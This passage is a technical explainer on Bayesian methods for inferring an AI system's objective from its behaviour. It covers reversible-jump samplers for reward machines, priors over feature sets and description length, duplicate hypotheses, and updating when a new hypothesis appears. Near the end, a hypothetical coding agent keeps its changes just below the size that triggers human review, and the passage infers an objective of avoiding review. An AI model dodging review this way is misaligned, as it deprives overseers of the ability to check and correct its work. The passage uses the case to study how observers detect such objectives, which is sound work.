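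The two-state machine for "go to the office", with the four labels and two reward values of the coffee task, has eight entries, so when the computer adds a third state, it redirects the coffee entry with probability 1/8. Each of the four entries in the new row has six options (three next states times two rewards), so a particular row has probability 1/1,296. Choosing the new state's number adds a factor of 1/2, which brings the probability of the proposal to 1/20,736. Undoing it has probability 1/4, with a factor of 1/2 for picking the right state to delete and another 1/2 for restoring the entry's old destination. The last factor in $r$ is 1/4 divided by 1/20,736, or 5,184.

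### Priors that cover several sizes

The prior ratio needs more care. An observer often knows the prior only up to a constant, as a score $\tilde{P}(R)$ that has to be divided by its total $Z_n$ over all allowed machines with $n$ memory states. If the sizes are equally probable, the ratio for a jump is

$$\frac{P(R')}{P(R)} = \frac{\tilde{P}(R')}{\tilde{P}(R)} \times \frac{Z_n}{Z_{n+1}}$$

Between machines of the same size the totals cancel, which is why Topper and colleagues never had to work them out.

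Suppose the observer gives every table a score of 1. There are about 33,000 times as many tables with three memory states as with two, so an observer who leaves out the totals treats three states as that much more probable before seeing any data. After the robot's detour to the coffee machine, this observer would favour the coffee table over the office table by 105 to 1, whereas including the totals gives odds of about 300 to 1 for the office table.

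Topper and colleagues' prior for simple machines needs a much smaller correction. The probabilities for each entry add up to one, so the total over all tables of a given size is one. But the search excludes machines without rewards or with unreachable states, and the remaining tables have total prior probabilities of 0.78 for two states and 0.62 for three. Dividing by these totals makes the office table about 700 times as probable as the coffee table before any data are seen, instead of 880 times.

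The coffee machine also has two copies, because swapping the numbers of "has coffee" and "finished" doesn't change how it works. In general, a machine whose $n$ states are all reachable appears as $(n-1)!$ different tables. The observer can count tables throughout and add up the visits to all copies, which halves the office's lead to about 350 to 1. Alternatively, they can number the states in the order that a fixed sweep through the labels first reaches them, and keep one table per machine. Both methods give the same answer if the prior is adjusted to match. If the observer instead chooses a prior for distinct machines but searches over all the tables, they will wrongly count a five-state machine 24 times and a three-state machine twice.

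Excluding unreachable states, which was meant to keep the same machine from appearing at several sizes, still allows some repeats. If the new row in the jump above copies the row for "on the way", the larger machine has three reachable states but gives the same rewards as the smaller one. To report the number of memory states, an observer should merge such duplicate states in every machine the search visits.

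As of December 2026, nobody appears to have carried out Topper and colleagues' suggestion of using reversible jumps for reward machines. Murjani and Patel (2026) review Bayesian inference over automata, or machines with finite memory, in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* and list no such method. The closest method they list, by Pfau and colleagues (2010), averages over the number of memory states but models sequences without actions. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) relax a different assumption by learning a machine without knowing the labels, but they do not infer probabilities over machines.

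### Why the search gets stuck

The jump to the copied row shows why such a sampler might be slow. The larger machine fits the robot's behaviour equally well, and its prior probability is about 1/6,300 of the smaller one's. The ratio $r$ is then 5,184/6,300, or about 0.83, so the computer would usually accept the jump. But it proposes this machine only once in about 10,000 additions, because it has to generate the row by chance.

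Copying an existing row on purpose does not make additions succeed more often. The computer then proposes the copied machine in one addition out of eight, but $q(R \to R')$ is larger too, which lowers the acceptance probability to 0.0006. About one addition in 12,500 succeeds either way. The obstacle is that the copied machine has a useless extra state and therefore a low prior probability. A better move copies the row and changes one other entry at the same time. This move can reach the coffee machine directly, and would do so about once in 800 attempts after the robot has made one detour.

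When a random walk stays within one size, shorter steps are accepted more often, so the programmer can always tune the step length. Fan and Sisson point out that there is no general equivalent for jumps between sizes. A jump succeeds only if it lands where the new hypothesis also fits well, and the two hypotheses' parameters may be largely unrelated. Fan and Sisson attribute reversible jump sampling's reputation for poor performance to badly designed jumps.

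The sampler's success can depend heavily on how its proposals are designed. Hastie and Green (2011), in *Model Choice using Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, compared two models of the number of goals in 1,040 English league football matches. The larger model had one extra parameter, for how much the scores vary. The sampler accepted practically no jumps when the proposals for this parameter were centred on 1, but worked well when they were centred on 0.015. Whoever designed the proposals therefore had to know roughly what the parameter's value was before running the search.

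Moving between hypotheses of different sizes is much harder when they have more parameters. Jasra, Stephens and Holmes (2007), in *Population-based reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo*, sorted 1,000 data points on gene activity in a malaria parasite into an unknown number of groups. They ran a standard sampler for 250,000 rounds from each of two starting points. The data supported both three to five groups and eight to eleven, but the sampler accepted fewer than 1 per cent of proposed jumps to a different number of groups and never crossed between the two ranges. Each new group required 28 random numbers at once. If each number independently had an even chance of being acceptable, all 28 would be acceptable about once in 270 million attempts. The longer the sampler stayed at one size, the better its parameters fitted the data there, and the less likely a jump became.

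They ran several walks in parallel. Some explore a flattened version of the posterior, in which jumps are easier, and the walks exchange positions from time to time. Sparse data also make jumps easier, because they leave the posterior flatter. After four moves by a robot, the likelihoods of rival machines differ by modest factors, whereas after 25,000 moves the likelihoods of even similar machines can differ by enormous factors.

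### How to tell

A stuck walk can look as though it has converged, because it keeps visiting the same few hypotheses and its estimates barely change. The observer should therefore start several walks at different sizes and compare how much time each one spends at every size. In Jasra and colleagues' case, a single walk could have appeared to give strong support to either range of group numbers. It also helps to track a quantity that means the same thing in every hypothesis, such as the likelihood. The reward in memory state 2 is unsuitable, because state 2 may mean "has coffee" at one point in the walk and "finished" at the next.

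Different checks can give very different results. Fan and Sisson applied three of them to five runs of 400,000 steps each, on enzyme measurements from 245 people. The runs passed one check after 10,000 steps, another after 166,000, and the third only after about 300,000. They recommend relying on the most conservative check. No check of this kind can detect a region that all the walks have missed.

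Estimating the probability of an unlikely hypothesis also takes a long run. If a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.001, about ten of 10,000 independent draws will land on it, give or take three. Successive steps of a walk are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Fan and Sisson describe an estimate that wastes less of the run by using the acceptance probabilities of all attempted jumps, including rejected ones.

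### Other ways to compare hypotheses

If the list of hypotheses is short, the observer can skip the jumps and calculate each marginal likelihood separately. This gives posterior probabilities, and for M1 and M2 it took one line of arithmetic. It is impractical for a long list. At a millisecond per planning problem, scoring the three-state machines in the coffee task, of which about a billion are distinct, would take 12 days, and scoring the four-state machines would take more than a thousand years. Combining the two approaches is often best, because wherever an exact formula can average over some parameters, the sampler has fewer numbers to match when it jumps.

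Sequential Monte Carlo replaces the single walk with thousands of hypotheses, called particles. The particles start as draws from the prior. The computer then brings in the data gradually by raising the likelihood to a power that grows from 0 to 1. At each stage it duplicates the particles that fit well, drops those that fit badly, and then moves the remaining ones at random. Each hypothesis's share of the final particles estimates its posterior probability.

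*Anchored Reversible Jump Sequential Monte Carlo* (van Assen and Hinne, 2026) uses the population of particles to design the jumps. Each particle has a set of parameters for every hypothesis and a marker for the hypothesis it currently represents. To jump to another hypothesis, a particle draws new parameters from a smooth curve fitted to the whole population's parameters for that hypothesis, so nobody has to know in advance where the good values lie. On the football data, the method accepted 92 per cent of jumps, compared with 58 per cent for the hand-tuned sampler, and produced over three times as many effectively independent draws per second. Van Assen and Hinne also used the hand-tuned jumps in a population of particles, which produced more than ten times as many such draws per second as the original sampler.

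The advantage is less clear on a harder problem, which compares two models of exchange rates with 17 and 21 parameters. The new method accepted only 7 per cent of jumps, slightly fewer than a rival method that trains neural networks to propose them. It produced about 580 times as many effective draws per second, but it ran on a graphics processor and the rival did not. Per million evaluations of the models, the new method produced an estimated 95 effective draws and the rival 78.

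Like the other samplers, this one gives posterior probabilities, but only for a fixed, finite list of hypotheses. An observer of an AI system would therefore have to set a maximum number of goals or memory states. The smooth curves also require numerical parameters, so reward machines would need a different way of proposing tables.

### Hypotheses written as code

A language model can write the hypotheses. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model examples of expert and random behaviour, and the model writes reward functions as short Python programs. A program's score depends on how well it separates states the expert visited from other states. The language model then receives the states that a program got wrong and revises the code, and the best programs are kept for the next round. For simulated walking robots, this took about 2,000 calls to the language model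 per task. In most tasks, new robots trained on the resulting rewards did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

GRACE returns only its best candidate, even when a close runner-up has a different objective. Its score also cannot serve as a marginal likelihood, because it is not the probability of the expert's actions. The programs take only the current state as input, so they could express "bring coffee to the office" only if the state recorded whether the robot had coffee. The earlier method in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) allows rewards that depend on past events but, like Zhou and Li's later work on reward machines, requires a person to write everything except some of the numbers.

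*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Bayesian model selection. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many Python programs that might have produced the observed actions. Each program predicts one action at every step. That action gets probability $1-\epsilon$, and the other actions share $\epsilon$ equally. The computer weights each program by its likelihood and by a prior that favours shorter programs. If there are six actions and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a correct prediction gives a program 45 times the weight that a wrong one would. A program that predicts 18 of 20 actions correctly therefore gets about 2,000 times the weight of an equally long program that predicts 16 correctly.

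In a gridworld, ROTE predicted the behaviour of people and of ten hand-written agents better than the rival methods did. In a household simulator, it was also the best at predicting which tool a language-model agent would use next. But its programs, like Orseau and colleagues' devices, describe behaviour and need not mention an objective. People were still much better than ROTE at predicting players who pursued a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

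ROTE's weights are posterior probabilities only among the programs that the language model wrote. Replacing unlikely programs with new ones improved early predictions when the initial set was small, but made less difference when it was large. If the model writes the same rule twice in different words, that rule gets double weight unless somebody merges the copies. Jha and colleagues' acceptance formula uses only the prior and the likelihood. Sampling from all possible programs would also require the probability that the language model turns one program into another, and the probability of the reverse.

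## What happens to the conclusion as more hypotheses are added?

When only corners A and B could be the robot's goal, its first three moves gave A a probability of 0.88, with α at 1. Suppose instead that any cell could be the goal, all equally likely beforehand. A run ends at the goal, so the moves rule out cells 1, 2 and 3 and leave 22 candidates. A's probability falls to 0.14 and B's to 0.02. The most probable goals are now cell 4 and the cell above it, at 0.23 each.

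A is still 7.4 times as probable as B, as it was before. The Bayes factor between two hypotheses depends only on how well those two predicted the moves. The posterior probability of A also depends on everything else on the list:

$$P(A \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid A)\,P(A)}{\sum_h P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

Each new hypothesis $h$ adds a term to the sum, and its prior probability comes from the existing hypotheses. If the priors of A and B shrink by the same proportion, the odds between them stay the same.

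In *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison*, FitzGerald, Hämmerer and colleagues (2019) call this fall in the posteriors model dilution. It affects every hypothesis, including the true one, and they consider the resulting probabilities too cautious. Whether that is fair depends on the prior. If the robot really could be going anywhere, 0.14 is the better figure, and 0.88 was overconfident. If most of the extra cells were never plausible, they should not have had equal shares. (A hypothesis that somebody thinks of only after seeing the data raises a further problem.)

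### Objectives built from a list of features

The number of hypotheses grows quickly when an objective can combine several features. For example, a coding agent's reward function might depend on whether the tests pass, how long the code is, and how pleased the user sounds. With $k$ candidate features there are $2^k$ subsets, and each subset is a hypothesis about which features matter.

An observer with no preference might give every subset the same prior probability. Alternatively, the observer could give every number of features from 0 to $k$ the same probability and divide it equally among the subsets of that size. A particular objective with $j$ features then has the prior probability

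$$P = \frac{1}{k+1}\binom{k}{j}^{-1}$$

| | Every subset equally likely | Every size equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| A given one-feature objective, k = 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 |
| A given one-feature objective, k = 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/420 |
| Expected number of features, k = 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of 6 to 14 features, k = 20 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Odds of no features against a given one, k = 20 | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

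Under both priors, each feature has an even chance of mattering, so the expected number that matter is half the total. But the equal-subset prior puts nearly all its probability on numbers close to half, while the equal-size prior gives every number the same probability.

Only the equal-size prior corrects for the number of comparisons, as Scott and Berger (2010) explain in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*. Suppose the data bear on each feature separately, and an irrelevant feature gets a Bayes factor of 5 in its favour by chance. Under the equal-subset prior, its probability of mattering is 5/6, whether the observer considers ten features or a thousand, so the number of false alarms grows in proportion to the number of features. Under the equal-size prior with $k$ features, if the others clearly don't matter, the prior odds against this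 one are $k$ to 1. The posterior odds against it are then 2 to 1 with ten features and 200 to 1 with a thousand.

The correction works because whether one feature matters is evidence about whether the others do. If $j$ of the other $k-1$ features matter, the equal-size prior gives the remaining one a probability of $(j+1)/(k+1)$. This is the rule that predicted the next graded run from earlier ones, applied to features instead of runs. If most of the other features are irrelevant, relevant ones are probably rare, so the remaining feature needs more evidence to be accepted. It needs less if nearly all the others matter.

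Scott and Berger tested both priors on simulated data with ten real effects of different sizes, to which they added irrelevant variables. A false alarm is an irrelevant variable with a posterior probability above one half.

| Irrelevant variables | 1 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, equal subsets | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| False alarms, equal sizes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of a moderate real effect, equal subsets | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
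| Probability of the same effect, equal sizes | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

With 90 irrelevant variables, the correction would probably lead the observer to dismiss a moderate effect that exists. On real data about ozone levels near Los Angeles, with 65 candidate terms, switching from equal prior probability for every subset of terms to equal prior probability for every subset size lowered one term's probability from 0.83 to 0.42.

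Any fixed probability of inclusion has the same defect as a probability of one half. Shah and colleagues' prior for rules about whole histories includes each possible clause with probability 0.8, so the expected number of clauses that apply is four out of five, or forty out of fifty. The marginal likelihood's penalty for flexibility doesn't correct this, because it depends on each hypothesis's parameters, not on the length of the list. The BIC also doesn't account for the number of candidate terms searched. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) calls this a drawback when only a few of many terms matter.

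Scott and Berger proved that estimating the share of relevant features from the data and using it as the prior can produce false certainty. If the hypothesis with no features has the highest marginal likelihood, even by a tiny margin, the best-fitting share is zero and "no features" gets a posterior probability of 1. With a single candidate feature, even prior odds and a Bayes factor of 0.9 for including the feature, that probability should be 0.53.

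A prior can give every size equal probability only if there is a largest size. Some structures have no obvious limit, such as reward machines, which can have any number of memory states. A prior that Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1939 handles these by giving each size a fixed fraction of the probability of the size before. If machines with one state have probability 1/2, those with two have 1/4, those with three have 1/8 and so on, the probabilities sum to 1 without a maximum size.

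### The same hypothesis listed twice

Suppose the observer's list contains corner A once and corner B nine times in different words, such as "the bottom right cell" and "the cell furthest from the top left". If all ten entries have equal priors, the observer has in effect assumed that B was nine times as likely as A before seeing any moves, and A's posterior probability after the three moves is only 0.45. More data would eventually favour A, but no data can distinguish the nine copies or reveal that they are copies.

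*Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) uses an example with one distinct model and nine nearly identical ones to explain why the models in an average should not overlap. Near-duplicates are a particular risk with methods such as ROTE, where a language model writes the hypotheses.

Lists of features have this problem too. Suppose a list has ten features, of which nine measure a user's approval, such as ratings, thanks and cheerful wording, and the tenth is speed. The nine may be almost interchangeable, yet the equal-subset prior gives a probability of 511/512 that at least one of them matters, compared with 1/2 for speed. The equal-size prior lowers the 511/512 to 9/10, which is still a strong bias towards approval. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the equal-size prior works far better with redundant variables.

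They also show that the marginal likelihood cannot fix this. Under a prior on the weights that accounts for the overlap between variables, a hypothesis has practically the same marginal likelihood however many copies it includes. The problem is worse if each copy's weight has its own independent prior, because each added copy widens the prior on the total weight on approval. The marginal likelihood then changes even though the hypotheses are really the same.

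Copies can also make a feature that matters look unimportant. If the data show that approval is the system's only objective but don't distinguish between the nine measures of it, each measure has a probability of just 0.11. An observer who checks them one at a time might conclude that none of them matters. The useful figure is the probability that at least one of them matters.

The simplest remedy is to assign prior probability to groups of similar hypotheses. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) does this for predictors, giving each group the same total and dividing it evenly among the group's members. In the robot's case, A would have a prior of 1/2 and each wording of B would have 1/18, which restores A's posterior of 0.88.

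Near-duplicates are harder to handle because someone has to decide how similar two hypotheses must be to count as duplicates. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the statistician Edward George proposed three ways to give similar models less weight, using neighbourhoods of models, correlations between variables or distances between pairs of models. The survey also reports that Moser and Hofmarcher compared a uniform prior, a neighbourhood prior and a prior that restricts how variables combine. The three priors produced about equally good predictions but very different results about which variables mattered. Duplicates, like spurious groups of goals, therefore matter less for predicting a system's behaviour than for identifying its objective.

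Similar behaviour in the observed data is a poor basis for grouping hypotheses. A robot heading for the depot and one heading for the charging point next door behave alike until the battery is full. Grouping them does no harm when predicting ordinary deliveries, but the observer may want to know which objective the robot has. A large group should also sometimes get extra weight. If training were as likely to produce each of nine distinct variants of an objective as to produce A, the variants together should have nine times the prior probability of A.

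*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) points out that stacking is immune to duplicate hypotheses. Stacking chooses the mixture of hypotheses that best predicts held-out data, and a second copy of a hypothesis adds nothing to that mixture. But the weights in the mixture are not probabilities that the hypotheses are true.

### Priors by length of description

An observer can also base the prior on description length. Each hypothesis is written as a string of bits in some fixed language, and an $\ell$-bit hypothesis has prior weight $2^{-\ell}$. If no complete description is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, even for an infinite list. Adding a long hypothesis barely lowers the prior probability of short ones, since a 30-bit hypothesis has a weight of about one in a billion.

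Such a prior automatically corrects for the number of comparisons. Picking out one feature from 1,000 takes about ten bits, which lowers the prior probability by a factor of about 1,000. The equal-size prior lowers the probability of a given one-feature objective by the same factor, relative to an objective with no features.

However, the description lengths depend on the language. If the language can describe a goal on the five-by-five board only by its row and column, all 25 cells have descriptions of about the same length and A has the posterior of 0.14 from above. Now suppose the language also has a word for "corner". One bit specifies whether the goal is a corner, and the rest specify which corner or which other cell, so a corner takes three bits and any other cell takes about 5.4. Adding this word raises A's probability after the same three moves from 0.14 to 0.44, and A is now the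 most probable goal by a wide margin.

For general-purpose programming languages, the invariance theorem limits this effect. A program in one language can run in another if a translator comes with it, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most the translator's length. Orseau and colleagues add that the prior's influence fades as the record of behaviour gets longer. With sparse data it may not fade enough, because a 100-bit translator allows the prior odds to change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

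In a small language, the designer's choices can have easily overlooked effects. Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024), in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs that choose well between options with unknown chances of reward. One strategy is to repeat a choice that earned a reward and switch after one that did not. A person would probably write this with an "if", but the search found a version that uses positions in a list and has a higher prior probability than the "if" version.

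Their prior also makes each whole number half as probable as the one before, so 20 is about half a million times less probable than 1. In some programs, a number plays the same role as α in the Boltzmann formula and must be large for choices to be nearly error-free, so the prior favours erratic strategies. This suits Correa and colleagues, who want to model the mental cost of a strategy. An observer who used the grammar to infer an AI system's objective would also be assuming that the system makes many mistakes.

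One could fit the language to known goals. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent games for a simulated child's bedroom and translated 98 of them into a purpose-built language. The five most common structures, mostly about throwing balls, made up almost half of all uses, while half of the 126 structures appeared only once. Short names for the common structures would shorten the descriptions of ordinary human goals but lengthen those of objectives that no person would think of. Some AI systems may have such objectives.

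The observer also chooses how strongly to penalise complexity. Orseau and colleagues suggest a lower prior for complicated goals, $2^{-2\ell}$, which reduces the prior probability of a 20-bit goal from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026), which selects models for brain data, found that the strength of the complexity penalty strongly influenced which model was selected. An observer can at least report the result under several penalties and in more than one description language.

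### How much data a longer list costs

Suppose a system chooses between two actions at each step. The true objective gives probability 0.8 to the action the system usually takes, and a rival gives each action 0.5. Each time the system takes its usual action, the odds for the true objective rise by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Each time it takes the other, they fall by a factor of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The average change in the logarithm of the odds per observation is

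$$K = 0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.193$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. If the true objective starts level with each of $N$ such rivals, the number of observations needed on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against all of them together is about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(20N)}{K}$$

| True objective against rival | 1 rival | 1,000 rivals | 1,000,000 rivals |
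|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 against 0.50 | 16 | 51 | 87 |
| 0.65 against 0.50 | 66 | 217 | 368 |
| 0.55 against 0.50 | 598 | 1,977 | 3,357 |

In the top row, making the list of hypotheses 1,000 times longer requires 36 more observations. Replacing the single rival with one whose predictions are much closer to the truth requires nearly 600 more. A long list of clearly different objectives therefore adds few observations, and one close rival can require more than a million distant ones do.

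By the same arithmetic, a longer description of the true objective requires more observations to offset it. In the top row, each bit by which it exceeds the rival's description requires 3.6 more observations. If a language adds 100 bits to the true objective's description and none to the rival's, offsetting the difference takes about 360 more observations.

These figures are averages, so some observers will need more observations. With a single rival hypothesis, the chance of having reached odds of 20 to 1 after 16 observations is only about 60 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 50 observations.

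Luck is a greater problem when the rival objectives also make confident predictions. Suppose there are 1,000 false objectives, and at every step each assigns a probability of 0.8 to an action chosen without regard to what the system does. Over 16 observations, the true objective will predict about 13 actions correctly, but there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one false objective will predict 14 or more. After 51 observations, the true objective will have predicted about 41 correctly and the luckiest false one about 37. Each extra correct prediction multiplies the odds by four, so the odds will favour the true objective over that rival by about 250 to 1.

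### Power when there are many systems

A study's statistical power is the chance that it reaches its threshold when the effect is real. Piray (2025) proposed a general way to calculate power for studies that compare computational models of behaviour. Most of these studies are in psychology and neuroscience, and Piray concluded that about 60 to 80 per cent of them have too little power.

Two commentaries dispute the estimate. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies* objects that power depends on how strongly a population favours one model over the others, and that Piray gave little consideration to how large this preference should be. This objection does not imply that the studies had enough data. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray’s power analysis for computational model selection* argues that some of the assumptions make power look too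 low and others too high. Such assumptions matter because, as the table above shows, a study with 50 observations has ample power if the true objective predicts actions with probability 0.8 but very little if the probability is 0.55.

Piray also warned against assuming that one model applies to every participant, known as fixed-effects selection, because it can produce very many false positives. Under this method, the observer multiplies the Bayes factors of all participants, so one unusual participant can decide the result. Suppose that the behaviour of 19 AI systems favours objective X over Y by 2 to 1 each, and the behaviour of a twentieth favours Y by ten million to 1. The product favours Y by about 19 to 1.

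Random-effects selection, the focus of Piray's framework, lets each system have its own objective and estimates the share of systems with each one. These estimates depend directly on how many objectives are listed. Under the usual flat prior on the shares, if all 20 systems clearly pursue X and there are $K$ objectives on the list, the estimated share for X is $21/(20+K)$. That is 0.95 with two objectives, 0.70 with ten and 0.30 with fifty. The flat prior implies that every listed objective has some followers, and 20 systems are too few to outweigh that assumption when there are fifty objectives.

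FitzGerald and colleagues propose treating the list of hypotheses as uncertain. Their method compares the full list with shorter ones and averages the results, weighting each list by how well it explains the data. Ten objectives give 1,023 possible lists, and averaging over all of them with equal priors raises the estimated share for X from 0.70 to 0.97. In their simulations of behavioural and brain-imaging data, this averaging gave more accurate probabilities than a fixed list did. It also includes a penalty for having considered the unpopular hypotheses, which deleting them by hand after seeing the results does not.

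## What if nobody has yet thought of the true objective?

Suppose the robot on the five-by-five board moves right twice to cell 3 and then spends 20 moves going up to cell 4 and back down. The observer's list contains only corner A and corner B, and α is 2. The steps up and down cancel out, leaving both corners with a posterior probability of one half, yet the robot is going to neither. It may be patrolling those two cells, an objective that isn't on the observer's list.

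Because Bayes' rule divides each hypothesis's score (its prior times its likelihood) by the total for the list, the posteriors add up to one even if every score is tiny. *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) shows how probabilities that add up to one over an incomplete list can lose someone money. Someone who gives three possibilities a probability of 1/3 each should accept £1 as a fair price for a bet that pays £3 if a particular one is true. If they buy all three bets, they break even if one of the three possibilities is true and lose £3 if the truth is a fourth, so they cannot gain.

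A closed list can also produce near-certainty. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes from a kitchen for Salmonella. She assumes that a clean kitchen infects one dish in 100 and a careless one infects one in five. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is clean and 0.00032 if it is careless. Starting from even odds, she becomes more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would give this result only about once in 3,000 inspections. Then it occurs to her that contaminated test strips would make every test positive. This explanation makes the results 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen does.

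### Checking a hypothesis on its own

A Bayes factor only compares hypotheses with each other, so it cannot show that all of them are bad. To find that out, the observer has to compare the data with what each hypothesis predicts. One good way is to choose a summary of the data and calculate how often the hypothesis would produce a value at least as extreme as the one observed. A low likelihood is not enough to reject a hypothesis, because any long record is improbable in its details. Even if a robot moves at random, its first 22 moves have a probability of only about 6 in 100 trillion.

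With α at 2, a robot heading for A makes a wrong move about once in 56 moves. In 22 moves the observer should expect 0.4 wrong ones, but the patrolling robot makes ten. The probability of ten or more is about 2 in a trillion, whether the goal is A or B. Both hypotheses fit the data badly, although the Bayes factor between them is exactly 1.

The result of the check depends on which summary of the data the observer chooses. If the observer adds random movement to the list, it gets nearly all the posterior probability. It also passes the check on wrong moves, since it predicts 11 moves away from A and the robot made ten. But each of the robot's last 19 moves reversed the one before. A randomly moving robot reverses a quarter of the time, so the probability of 19 reversals in a row is about 4 in a trillion. The observer discovers this failure only if they think to count reversals. If they choose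 a summary because it looks odd in the data, the failure will seem more surprising than it is.

When a check fails, the observer can't tell from the failure alone which assumption is wrong. The robot may have an objective that isn't on the list, or the observer may have assumed the wrong planner, much as the inspector was wrong about her test strips.

### A hypothesis for everything else

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the listed hypotheses is true. This reserves some probability for ideas nobody has had yet. But the catch-all makes no predictions, so it gives the data no definite probability.

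Suppose an observer reads the log of a coding agent and considers two objectives. Passing the tests has a prior of 0.5, finishing quickly has 0.4, and the catch-all gets the remaining 0.1. The log has a probability of 0.001 if the agent wants to pass the tests and 0.0005 if it wants to finish quickly. If $x$ is the unknown probability of the log under the catch-all, the posterior for passing the tests is

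$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.001}{0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.4 \times 0.0005 + 0.1\,x}$$

The posterior probability that the system's objective is to pass the tests is 0.71 if $x$ is 0 and 0.005 if $x$ is 1. The observer can still say that this objective is 2.5 times as probable as finishing quickly, because $x$ cancels in that ratio.

Philosophers disagree about whether even the prior of 0.1 makes sense. Wenmackers and Romeijn think the catch-all should have no definite prior, because it is not based on any theory. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the catch-all has a clear meaning for somebody who cannot describe the possibilities it covers.

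De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people often know useful things about possibilities they cannot describe. For example, someone who has heard only of novels and poetry and gets a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature can reasonably think it is probably neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed can likewise expect the present ones to fail. She adds that it can be just as hard to assign probabilities to hypotheses that are already listed. She uses these points to defend orthodox Bayesianism, in which the space of possibilities never changes and a new idea only divides a region that the observer's probabilities already covered.

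Her argument is persuasive for the prior. If researchers had trained 20 systems to pursue known objectives, and the observer's usual list had omitted the true objective for six of them, the rule used to predict the next graded run would give the catch-all a prior of 7/22, or about 0.32. The probability of the data under the catch-all is harder to settle. The observer could substitute a very flexible hypothesis, such as Orseau and colleagues' class of devices, for the catch-all. This gives a definite number, but the substitute may not include the true objective either.

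### Adding a hypothesis after seeing the data

On rereading the log, the observer notices that the agent keeps its changes just below the size that triggers human review. Perhaps its objective is to avoid review. The log has a probability of 0.02 under this hypothesis, 20 times its probability under the better of the other two.

Bayes' rule has no step for adding a hypothesis. An unlisted hypothesis in effect has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore propose a second update rule, as part of what they call open-minded Bayesianism. If the new hypothesis gets probability $p$, every old one shrinks by the same factor:

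$$P_{\text{new}}(H_i) = (1-p)\,P_{\text{old}}(H_i)$$

The ratios between the old hypotheses therefore stay the same.

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe three ways to apply the rule. In the "silent" version, the observer never mentions the catch-all, treats every probability as conditional on the current list, and chooses the new hypothesis's posterior directly. In the "vocal" version, the observer includes symbols for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood in every calculation, retroactively gives the new hypothesis part of the catch-all's prior, and then updates on all the data. They prefer a hybrid, in which the observer uses the silent version until someone proposes a new hypothesis and then briefly switches to the vocal one.

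The table shows two possible results for the coding agent. In both, the objective of avoiding review gets half of the catch-all's 0.1, and the calculation leaves out the other half.

| Objective | Posterior before the new idea | Posterior if the log counts for the new idea | Posterior if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Finish quickly | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
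| Avoid review | not listed | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In the third column, avoiding review has a retrospective prior of 0.05 and a score of 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. The other two score 0.0005 and 0.0002. In the last column, the observer leaves the catch-all at 0.1 after reading the log, because there is no rule for updating it, and then gives half of it to the new idea.

The argument for 0.59 is that evidence is no weaker when the observer thinks of the explanation late. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century, and physicists still counted the oddity as strong support for the theory. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that ordinary Bayesian updating has trouble with such cases, because the observer has already updated on the old evidence before anyone proposes the theory.

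The argument for 0.05 is that the observer found the new objective by looking at the log, so we would expect it to fit well. As an extreme example, the observer could propose that the robot follows the script "right, right, up, down". The robot's four moves then have a probability of 1, compared with 1/256 under random movement. But there are 256 possible scripts of four moves, and the observer would have proposed a different one if the robot had moved differently. If all the scripts share one prior equally, the average probability they give the observed moves is 1/256, the same as under random movement.

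The same correction works for less extreme cases. Suppose the observer would have been equally ready to propose nine other objectives after reading different logs, and none of the nine explains this log. Avoiding review then gets a tenth of the 0.05, and its posterior is 0.125. With about 26 such objectives in total, its posterior falls to 0.05. Ignoring the log is therefore equivalent to assuming that the new objective was one of about 26 that the observer might have proposed after reading a log. The resulting penalty seems too large for avoiding review, which many observers would have listed with a little more thought beforehand, but it is far too small for a rule that nobody would have written down without seeing the log.

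New data make the choice less important. If a second log has the same probabilities as the first, the posterior for avoiding review rises from 0.59 to 0.97 for an observer who counted the first log, and from 0.05 to 0.56 for one who ignored it. A third such log brings the second observer to 0.97 as well. Ignoring the first log therefore loses about one log's worth of evidence, which matters a great deal when there is only one log.

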